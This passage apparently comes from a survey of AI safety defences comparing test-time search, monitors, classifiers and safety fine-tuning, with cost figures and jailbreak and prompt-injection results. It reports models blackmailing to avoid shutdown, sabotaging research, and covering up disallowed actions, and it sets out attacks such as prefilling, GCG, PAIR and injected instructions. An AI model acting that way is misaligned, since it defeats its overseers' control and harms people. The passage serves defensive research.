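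SAFFRON-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to bring the rate down to about 0.4, while best-of-N needed about 190, even with the same shared caching. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2 TFLOP to process a 100-token prompt and generate a 32-token answer. SAFFRON-1's search therefore used nearly 30 times as much compute as a single answer of that size.

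Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, found an alternative that takes less compute than drawing more samples. They attacked models that reason step by step about images and text, sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step and chose the safest. Even the safest candidate's score stayed below their safety threshold, because the models almost never proposed a safe step. When they inserted the words "Wait, think safely" before sampling, two candidates could be enough to meet the threshold.

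Their full method inserts this phrase only when a step scores as unsafe, and inserting it within the first three steps was usually enough. On one benchmark, the method lowered the success rate of attacks on one model from 69% to under 6%. The researchers chose the phrase using examples from the same four benchmarks they tested on, so it may work less well against other attacks.

### Fine-tuning against the same attack

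The SAFFRON-1 tests stop after 32 tokens, but an answer that begins safely may turn harmful later, and longer answers take more compute to search. The tests also concentrate on prefilling, so they provide little evidence about other jailbreaks. Each scorer works only with models that share its tokenizer. Search protects only models that developers keep on their own servers, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the search.

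Qiu and colleagues compared SAFFRON-1 with a trained-in defence, but only on the style of the answers. The defence, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), fine-tunes a model on harmful answers that turn into refusals. About 77% of that model's answers began with "I cannot fulfill your request". SAFFRON-1's answers were more varied, and some directed the user to sources of support.

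The 2024 paper tested fine-tuning against the same attack on the same dataset. When the attacker supplied ten tokens, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 51.5% to 2.9%. The training used 256 safety examples, along with ordinary ones to preserve the model's usefulness, and it adds no search to each answer. The two defences are not directly comparable, because this model resisted the attack better to begin with. But search never brought the success rate close to 2.9%, so fine-tuning is the better defence to try first for a developer worried mainly about prefilling.

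The fine-tuning examples closely resemble a prefilling attack, and the training helped less against other attacks. Against GCG, an automated attack that optimises a string of text to add to the prompt, the same training lowered the success rate only from 36.5% to 18.4%.

### Measured serving costs in 2026

Counts of arithmetic operations do not show how long a user waits. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) recommends reporting the compute used to write answers separately from the compute used to score them, along with delay and memory use. Few measurements are reported this way, but several papers from 2026 give the total extra compute or time. This extra ranges from about 1% to more than five times the original, depending mainly on whether the system writes alternative answers.

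*ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports timings for several defences on a single graphics processor. The paper's own method adjusts the first few tokens of an answer towards those that a small safety-trained model would choose. It then completes three candidates, and a judge selects the safest. On Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average time per answer from 3.3 seconds to 16.9. The other defences took 2.4 to 6 times as long as generating an answer with no defence.

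With one candidate and no judge, ALIGNBEAM took about twice as long as generating with no defence and kept about 80% of the safety gain. As with Ghosal and colleagues' inserted phrase, most of the benefit came from changing how the answer begins. The method was much weaker against WildJailbreak, a set of longer and more elaborate attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the refusal rate by about 6 percentage points on WildJailbreak, compared with 77 on the simpler requests in AdvBench.

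A monitor that only stops harmful answers uses less compute than search because it doesn't generate alternative answers. *ADTGuard* (2026) checks every token during generation, which increased the time to generate a 1,024-token answer from 19.3 seconds to 21.7, or about 12%. According to *PGuard* (2026), running a second large model as a guard can raise serving costs to 2.7 times the original, while its own guard, built into the main model, adds 3.6% for text.

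Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a similar saving for its filters against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. The first version increased compute use by 23.7%, and its replacement adds roughly 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that a probe screens all the traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier for a second check. The probe is a weighted sum of internal values that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation.

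Testers found one serious vulnerability in this filter in about 198,000 attempts, a lower rate than for any of the versions in the same paper that used more compute. Developers could save compute on a search in the same way, by running it only on requests that a probe flags.

### Training once or paying for every answer

Whether training or search is cheaper depends on how many answers the system gives. Let T be the one-time cost of training a constraint into the policy and S the one-time cost of building a scorer. Let *s* be the extra cost per answer with search, and *t* the extra cost per answer with the trained policy, which is often zero. The total costs are equal after

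n* = (T − S) / (s − t)

answers. Search is cheaper below that number and training is cheaper above it. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses a formula of the same form to work out when collecting examples from an expensive model pays for itself.

The numbers in this example are invented, although the compute used for search is close to SAFFRON-1's. Suppose fine-tuning takes 720,000 TFLOP, building the scorer takes 20,000, and the trained policy needs no extra compute per answer. An ordinary answer takes 2 TFLOP and a searched one takes 60.

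| Test-time method (invented figures) | Extra cost per answer | Answers needed to repay training |
|---|---|---|
| Search on every request | 58 TFLOP | about 12,000 |
| Search on 5.5% of requests | 3.2 TFLOP on average | about 220,000 |
| Monitor that adds 1% | 0.02 TFLOP | 35 million |

A service that gives a million answers a day would reach the first figure in under 20 minutes and the last in five weeks. If developers have to retrain after every new jailbreak, they spend T each time, and training uses less compute than search only if the service gives more than n* answers between revisions. The calculation leaves out staff time and testing, which may cost more than the computation for a small fine-tuning run. It also assumes that the two methods protect equally well, but the results on prefilling give reason to doubt this.

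*Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents, which can reason from scratch on every task or reuse rules compiled once from earlier tasks. Compiling the rules cost between $1.28 and $2.44 per subject area. Compiling is worthwhile when the same knowledge applies to every task. By the same reasoning, training suits a fixed ban on certain content better than it suits a limit that depends on the details of each request.

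Larger models may need to produce fewer answers before safety training uses less total compute than search. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training was needed to reduce the success rate of GCG attacks to 10%. The compute required grew as the 0.6 power of the number of parameters, but as a share of the original training compute it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The compute needed to search for an answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, provided the scorer grows with the policy. On those assumptions, a model ten times as large would reach the point where training uses less compute than search after about 60% fewer answers. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, and the estimate may not hold for other attacks or training methods.

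## Training safe behaviour into the weights, with and without search

A constraint trained into the policy adds little computation per answer, but this helps only if the policy also behaves safely in situations its training examples did not cover. Researchers tested this on language models in 2026, with mixed results. Others use search to produce the training examples, and have measured how much searching again at test time adds after training.

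### Training on one situation and testing on another

In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models and those of other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would prevent this. They tested models on three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt the model with an unethical way to reach its goal: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

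The researchers blame the misbehaviour mainly on a gap in the training data. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model acts by itself and uses tools. They think that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that misbehave. In one version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

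They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples:

| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that resist the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

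The advice examples differ most from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments on it, but they worked as well as a set of honeypots 28 times as large. Their effect depended on the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

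Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of situations, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases that resemble the test, because this makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

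Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have scored perfectly on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is weak evidence of good character, because that model was also trained on honeypots.

Another approach trains the model on documents instead of conversations. In one experiment, training on a large set of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, on smaller models, the advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning also rewarded harmlessness, so the experiment did not test whether the advantage would survive training that encourages conflicting behaviour.

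### When later training conflicts with earlier training

Training on such documents between the original training and fine-tuning is called midtraining, and it can determine what a model learns from fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values depending on their midtraining documents.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily later training can undo this effect. The models choose crews for trading voyages in a fictional world. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another describes dispatchers who maximise profit. In the fine-tuning examples, the crew the charter requires is also the most profitable, so the examples fit both motives. In the test, the two motives lead to different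 crews.

After midtraining on 190 million tokens about the charter, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose the charter's crew 90% of the time. The rate fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones where the right answer was profitable but broke the charter. In the opposite experiment, the same share of pro-charter examples lowered a profit-seeking model's rate of profitable choices from 92% to 46%.

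These few examples had such a large effect partly because the other 98% fitted both motives and so favoured neither. But a developer may not notice that 2% of a large dataset rewards the wrong motive. Asking the model would not have revealed the change, because in ordinary chats it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. It had also become more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more readily as the charter's crew became more expensive.

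A second experiment tested missing examples instead of conflicting ones. The midtraining documents covered all seven rules, but fine-tuning demonstrated only five. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of tests, compared with 19% after midtraining on unrelated documents. The difference was smaller for Gemma 3 27B, at 37% compared with 26%. Both models benefited less when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

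The effect of midtraining also depended on the fine-tuning method. On another Gemma model, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when the model then learned from demonstrations, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still chose the profitable crew.

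These results are compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, because Anthropic's later training stages supported the documents. Baines and colleagues also conclude that midtraining helps when later training demonstrates the full set of rules. Their fine-tuning was short and omitted the usual RLHF, and they caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading companies.

Safety training has not eliminated misbehaviour in current models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, is turning to present-day safety work partly because it needs to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

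In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, which do not exist for failures that nobody has noticed yet.

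### Using tree search to produce training examples

STAIR, which uses tree search to produce safety training data, aims for broader protection by teaching a model to reason about a request before it answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training mostly teaches quick refusals, which fail once a jailbreak gets past the first few words.

The method starts by having GPT-4o rewrite the answers in 20,000 ordinary examples as reasoning steps followed by a final answer. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model the format. The model then builds search trees with a version of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) in which each node is a complete reasoning step. It samples several next steps from each partial line of reasoning and continues until it reaches final answers.

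The model also rates its own final answers for helpfulness, H, and safety, S. Both ratings run from −1 to 1, and a safe answer has a positive S. The search combines them in a single reward:

R = S·H + 2S = S(H + 2)

Since H + 2 always lies between 1 and 3, R has the same sign as S, and every safe answer scores higher than every unsafe one. Helpfulness raises the reward of a safe answer and lowers that of an unsafe one, because clearer instructions for causing harm are worse. The ratings below are invented, for a request for dangerous instructions:

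| Final answer | H | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.9 | −0.8 | −2.32 |
| Vague instructions | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.20 |
| Flat refusal | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Refusal that offers a safe alternative | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.16 |

Unlike in Safe RLHF, developers therefore don't need to find the right penalty λ. But the guarantee that a safe answer scores higher than an unsafe one applies only to final answers. The value of a reasoning step is the average reward of the answers that follow it, so a step that sometimes leads to an unsafe answer can score higher than one that never does. For example, a step that leads to the safe alternative four times in five and to vague instructions the fifth time has a value of 1.49, while a step that always leads to a flat refusal has a value of 1.35.

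Once the trees are complete, the program pairs reasoning steps that continue the same line of reasoning. It keeps a pair only if the values differ by enough and the better step's value is high enough. Training then applies DPO to single steps, minimising

−ln σ( β ln[π(z⁺)/π_ref(z⁺)] − β ln[π(z⁻)/π_ref(z⁻)] )

Here z⁺ is the better step and z⁻ the worse one, and their probabilities depend on the request and the reasoning so far. The reference policy π_ref is the model before this round of training, β scales the comparison, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better step becomes more likely relative to the worse one. This model also learns from the unsafe branches of its trees, unlike an agent trained behind a shield, which never experiences the actions that the shield blocks.

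The improved model builds new trees for the next round. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds and also used the trees to train a process reward model, which can guide best-of-N or beam search at test time.

### How much training and search each contribute

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and disguised the requests with two jailbreak methods. The test scores answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results at each stage were:

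| Stage | Score | Gain over the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.405 | – |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning steps | 0.654 | 0.248 |
| After the first round of tree search and training | 0.696 | 0.042 |
| After the second round | 0.797 | 0.102 |
| After the third round | 0.880 | 0.083 |
| Third-round model with beam search at test time | 0.939 | 0.059 |

The trained model achieves 89% of the total improvement without search, and search at test time adds the remaining 11%. The first fine-tuning stage, which used GPT-4o's rewritten answers and no search, supplied 47% of the total. Tree search also contributed indirectly, through three rounds of training on its results that supplied another 42%.

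Search at test time still closed about half the gap between the trained model's score and a perfect score. Most of the gain was against PAIR, a jailbreak in which another language model keeps revising the prompt, where beam search raised the score from 0.792 to 0.899. Against the other method, which uses persuasion, the trained model already scored 0.968, and search raised this to 0.979.

Search helped less when the policy was weaker. Best-of-4 with a process reward model raised the score from 0.654 to 0.673 before the first round of tree-based training, and from 0.696 to 0.738 after it. A single answer from the model after that round was therefore safer than the best of four from the model before it. The gain from beam search on the final model is not strictly comparable, because beam search is a different kind of search. Still, the trend fits the earlier retry example, in which the same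 verifier left far fewer unsafe answers when the policy was safer to begin with.

Training did not make the model less helpful overall. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4's in 38.7% of cases, compared with 25.6% for the original model. Search at test time added more than 3 percentage points.

A weakness of the method is that the safety ratings come from the model itself. If the model fails to detect some type of harm, it rates harmful answers of that type highly, and training then makes them more likely. The process reward model learns from the same ratings, so search at test time would probably repeat the mistake. Averaging many ratings reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

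### Robot planners trained on verified plans

*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which have several researchers in common, avoid this problem by using a program as the judge. Both train language models to write plans for robots. They describe each task in a formal language that specifies the available actions, the conditions for each action, the goal and the safety rules. One rule might require a robot to tighten the lower nuts before the upper ones.

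A conventional planning program searches for a plan that reaches the goal and obeys the rules, and a verifier checks it. The language model first learns to write such plans directly. It then writes several plans for the same problem, the verifier scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the plans with above-average scores more likely. The researchers then tested the models with and without SafePilot, a system that sends the model the errors the verifier finds and prompts it for a new plan. Each result in the table comes from 200 test problems, and the number of attempts includes the first plan.

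| Model | Success without feedback | Success with verifier feedback | Average attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen-LLM (14B): untrained | 1% | 25% | 4.13 |
| SafeGen-LLM (14B): after both stages | 95.5% | 97.5% | 1.16 |
| SLoSa (8B): untrained | 0% | 0.5% | 3.00 |
| SLoSa (8B): after the first stage | 62% | 68% | 1.74 |
| SLoSa (8B): after both stages | 74% | 77.5% | 1.50 |

Feedback did not make up for missing the second stage of training. SLoSa's 8-billion-parameter model had a higher success rate after both stages without feedback than after one stage with it. Feedback added 6 points after the first stage and 3.5 after the second. With feedback, SafeGen-LLM solved four more problems out of 200.

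The verifier also stops bad plans, a benefit that success rates don't measure. It rejects 26% of the fully trained SLoSa model's plans, which would otherwise reach the robot, and the robot carries out only plans that pass. Most of the rejected plans contained an action whose conditions were not met. None was rejected for breaking a safety rule, but the verifier tests those rules only on plans that pass the earlier checks.

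The verifier checks plans only against what the formal description includes. Xu and colleagues tried a fully trained 4-billion-parameter model on a desktop robot arm, and the verifier accepted 19 of its 30 plans. The arm completed 14 of those 19. In the other five, it placed a block badly or the stack grew beyond its reach.

SLoSa's training data offers a way to avoid ambiguous examples like those in the charter experiment. Xu and colleagues keep a problem only if its safety rule makes the original plan unacceptable, so a model can't learn the right answer while ignoring the rule. After the first training stage on such problems, the 4-billion-parameter model produced 119 plans that reached the goal, and one of them broke a rule. The count was 6 of 112 when the rule made no difference in half of the training problems, and 28 of 35 when training ignored safety rules altogether. The difference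 between one and six could be chance, but the last result clearly shows that learning to reach the goal did not teach the model to obey the rules.

Neither project shows that a planner can handle an unfamiliar type of task. Fan and colleagues report generalisation across four types, all of which their models had trained on. They also tested SafeGen-LLM, which had learned only from the formal language, on the same problems in ordinary English. Its success rate fell from 95.5% to 84%, and safety violations rose from 0.5% to 4%.

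### What moving search into the weights saves and loses

Distilling a search means training a policy to produce directly what the search would have found. With STAIR, building one search tree takes about 15 seconds. On StrongREJECT, the trained model answers in 0.31 seconds, compared with 0.25 for the original model and 1.07 for best-of-8 with the trained model. The whole training process took 30 hours on eight GPUs. If each tree occupies one GPU, which is consistent with that total, building trees for about 58,000 requests would use as much GPU time as the training did.

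The robot planners save time because they need fewer retries. With verifier feedback, SLoSa's second training stage reduced the average output per problem from 2,180 tokens to 1,783. On a small computer suitable for a robot, the 8-billion-parameter model typically takes 16 seconds to write a plan, so each retry adds a noticeable delay.

Distillation could also replace the conventional planner's search, but the evidence is incomplete. On a set of large block-stacking problems, the planner that Fan and colleagues used for their training data solved 46% within five minutes. GPT-5.2 solved all of them in about 100 seconds each. The researchers used GPT-5.2 because the problems were too hard for their own trained models, so the test does not show that a small distilled planner can do the same.

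A distilled policy no longer searches through alternatives for each request. It relies on patterns learned from the problems that the search covered in training, and those patterns may not fit a new attack or task. Distillation can also lose much of the search's ability on familiar problems. For example, AlphaGo Zero's network played far worse without search, even after training on the search's results.

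To change the safety standard, a developer using STAIR would have to build new search trees and retrain the model. Distillation also removes the final check on each output, but developers can keep the verifier and run it on the trained policy's answers. With SafeGen-LLM, checking plans and retrying those that failed meant generating only about 16% more plans than with no retries, because most first attempts passed.

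## Longer reasoning as a defence and its dependence on training

A language model can also check its own work. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and in those steps they use the same weights to propose, check and revise an answer.

Developers therefore do not need to build or run the separate scorer that search requires. Each reasoning step also builds on the previous ones, so the model can reach an answer that independent samples would rarely contain. But the check shares the policy's blind spots. Suppose a model can never recognise 10% of attacks, and each round of checking catches half of the remaining attacks that it can recognise. One round leaves 55% of attacks undetected and five rounds leave 13%, but no amount of reasoning brings the figure below 10%.

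### Where more reasoning defeated attacks

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They raised the compute by requesting more reasoning effort and did not train the models against the attacks used in the tests.

Most of their tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by 7. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for most attacks, at a given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some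 cases it rose first, apparently because the model needed a certain amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per successful attack at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning did not help when the rule was unclear. An automated attacker could reword a harmful request until it had no obvious harmful purpose, and succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model's policies, which allow some general information, and the grader's stricter standard.

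Attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, except at the lowest level. The extra reasoning may not have caused these failures, since a confusing attack could both prolong the reasoning and mislead the model. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a safe response. The model must distinguish instructions from other text, rules must exist for the case, the model must know them, and it must be able to apply them to unfamiliar inputs. Their experiments concern only the last.

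### Visible reasoning as a weakness

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of reasoning by budget forcing, in which a program ends the reasoning at a token limit and prompts the model for its final answer. If the model would stop early, the program adds "Wait," and the model continues.

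The researchers measured robustness as the share of attacks a model resists. When they raised the reasoning budget from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B's robustness rose from about 35% to 75% against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process. It rose from about 60% to 80% against attempts to extract a secret from the model's instructions. In both tests, the prompt told the model what to protect or ignore. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

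These results count only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues looked for forbidden content in the reasoning itself, robustness fell as the reasoning budget grew. R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by 20 to 40 percentage points.

A simple probability argument explains the direction of this effect. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something forbidden, whatever came before it, the chance that *L* tokens reveal it somewhere is at least

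1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If each token in a reasoning chain has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing harmful information, regardless of the tokens before it, the chance that the chain reveals some is at least roughly 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Even if the risk per token has no fixed minimum, adding text to a chain can't remove what it has already revealed.

How much a lapse in the reasoning matters depends on the attacker's aim. If a secret key or dangerous instructions appear in visible reasoning, they have leaked. In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output, so a lapse that the model later corrects may do no harm. Wu and colleagues make this qualification themselves.

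Hiding the reasoning removes only part of the risk. In a public competition, participants extracted hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also act on a bad intermediate step before correcting it. In a simulation of such tool use, the robustness of one Phi model fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

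### The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis

Zaremba and colleagues found much smaller gains with images. They tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures, on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images that other researchers had altered slightly to mislead Google's Bard. The attack success rate fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of compute.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which states that extra computation at test time helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A safety instruction can protect a model only if the model can still follow instructions after an attacker has distorted its input. A model that has learned to follow instructions, and separately to interpret distorted images, may be able to combine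 the two abilities, which the paper calls compositional generalisation.

They tested the idea on three vision-language models, which take both images and text. All three share the LLaVA design but differ in adversarial training:

- LLaVA-v1.5 has none.
- FARE-LLaVA has an image encoder that its developers fine-tuned on altered images, changing each colour value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.
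- Delta2-LLaVA learned from images with changes of up to 8, both when its encoder first learned to interpret images and when the model learned to follow instructions about them.

On attacked versions of four standard benchmarks, their average scores were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5.

In the first experiment, an image contained an insulting message, and the attacker altered the image to make the model repeat it. The attacker could read the model's weights and change each colour value by up to 16. The researchers ran the attack with and without a written instruction to describe only the non-text parts of the image. In both cases, they began the model's answer with a correct description of the picture.

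They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model gives the attacker's text a lower probability:

| Model | Adversarial training | Loss after 100 steps, without → with instruction | Loss after 300 steps, without → with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 6.4 → 2.9 | 2.0 → attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | light | 7.5 → 9.3 | 7.0 → 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | extensive | 13.5 → 21.2 | 12.4 → 21.1 |

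The instruction hurt the weakest model, made little difference to the middle one by the end, and greatly helped the strongest. The loss is a negative logarithm, so an increase of 7.7 makes the attacker's text at least 2,000 times less likely.

This result depended on the description the researchers supplied. Without it, the instruction added no robustness to any model. With random words in its place, the instruction raised the strongest model's loss only from 11.4 to 12.5. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the description helps because it lets the model obey the instruction by stopping. In ordinary use, the model would have to write that safe beginning itself. The table therefore shows that a trained model can benefit from an instruction under attack, but it does not measure the benefit of longer reasoning.

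### Adding computation to stronger and weaker models

The second experiment increased the computation by lengthening the prompt. The attacker tried to make the model call a soccer ball a cube, for example. The prompt included an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the image, followed by repeated copies of a sentence saying that the ball was round. Five copies of the sentence raised the average number of attack steps needed from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE-LLaVA and from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. These averages cover four images and three kinds of question, with colour changes of up to 64.

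Counting attack steps can exaggerate such a difference. Suppose the sentence gives a strong model and a weak one the same extra margin of safety, but each attack step removes a tenth of that margin in the strong model and all of it in the weak one. The attacker then needs ten more steps against the strong model and one more against the weak one, even though the strong model used the text no better. The prompt also supplied the right answer, so the experiment tested obedience to the text more than reasoning.

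RICH also predicts that a weaker model should benefit more when the attack stays closer to what the model saw in training. With colour changes of up to 16, the text increased the steps needed against FARE-LLaVA by 45%, compared with 37% for changes of up to 64, a small difference given the variation between images. A repeat of the test with a slightly different prompt gave increases of 76% at the limit of 16 and 11% at 64, which supports the prediction better.

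For a third experiment, they returned to Attack-Bard and asked models to choose a label for each picture, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. These attacks were weaker because the attacker had designed them for other models. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Original images, direct → with reasoning | Altered images, direct → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
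| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |

The researchers found statistically significant gains on altered images only for the two models with adversarial training. But this does not show that those models gained more than LLaVA-v1.5. With 200 images, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is only six images.

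Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on the original images. With reasoning, LLaVA-v1.5 labelled 82% of them correctly, about ten points more than either of the adversarially trained models.

### Model size and other explanations

The two largest models in the table, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, had no adversarial training, and reasoning helped them little on altered images, so size alone does not make reasoning an effective defence. The comparison is rough because these models come from different families and chose among 1,000 labels instead of 30. It also does not show whether a larger model would benefit more from the same adversarial training.

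A fourth experiment controls for size much better. McDonald and colleagues took InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, which had already learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned only its image encoder on attacked images. They then used budget forcing to extend the reasoning of both the original and the fine-tuned model to thousands of tokens per image, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Only the fine-tuned model became significantly more robust with longer reasoning. The two models were the same size and had the same reasoning training, so neither factor can explain the difference.

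For an altered picture of a weevil, the fine-tuned model's reasoning mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned the snout four times and concluded that it was absent, and the model gave the wrong answer.

This example suggests a simpler mechanism than the one in RICH. If the attack destroys the relevant information before reasoning starts, further reasoning cannot recover it. This fits another test, in which the three LLaVA models described the Attack-Bard images and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose labels from the descriptions alone. Claude received ordinary text, so it had no trouble following its instructions. LLaVA-v1.5 described an altered picture of a bird as a person swimming, and more reasoning by Claude did not improve the results from that model's descriptions.

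Lost information can't explain the soccer-ball experiment as easily, because the prompt stated the correct answer in words. Adversarial training may therefore help in two ways, by preserving visual information and by preserving the model's ability to follow instructions. The experiments are good evidence that the benefit of extra computation depends on trained robustness, but they do not separate these two mechanisms. Similarly, KataGo, a very different system, needed adversarial training before a short search could defeat known attacks.

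More adversarial training doesn't always increase the benefit of reasoning. Some versions of InternVL trained with more weight on resisting attacks gained less from longer reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the improvement that reasoning could have added.

### Correcting the first steps

Training a model to reason can weaken its safety. One set of image-based jailbreaks succeeded 19% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69% of the time against R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it. Ghosal and colleagues removed most of this vulnerability by inserting the phrase "Wait, think safely". They argue that reasoning training leaves safe behaviour in the weights but makes it very unlikely under attack. If so, an early correction works because the later reasoning steps continue from a safer start.

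Their comparison of phrases shows that more reflection alone is not enough to reach the safety threshold. "Wait, think again" left the next steps below it, while phrases that mentioned safety raised them above it. This may help explain why budget forcing, which adds only "Wait,", did little against harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

Shortening the reasoning was a poor alternative. On average across several models, two methods that did so lowered the attack success rate from 44% to about 31%, but they also reduced accuracy on a test of visual mathematics from 63.5% to between 53% and 54.4%. Inserting the phrase lowered the attack success rate to 5.3% with almost no loss of accuracy, and added less than a second per answer. However, a separate classifier triggers the phrase, so the model does not correct itself unaided.

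### Reasoning and robustness in 2026

Newer models still vary in how much they benefit from reasoning. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine leading reasoning models under pressure over several turns of conversation. Most resisted significantly better than ordinary chat models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. Self-doubt and conformity to social pressure accounted for half of the failures. A defence based on the model's confidence, which had worked for ordinary models, failed for the reasoning models because long reasoning made them overconfident.

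*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models that reason in a few internal states are generally more vulnerable than those that reason in text. The paper suggests that a longer written chain gives a model more chances to reconsider a misleading early signal.

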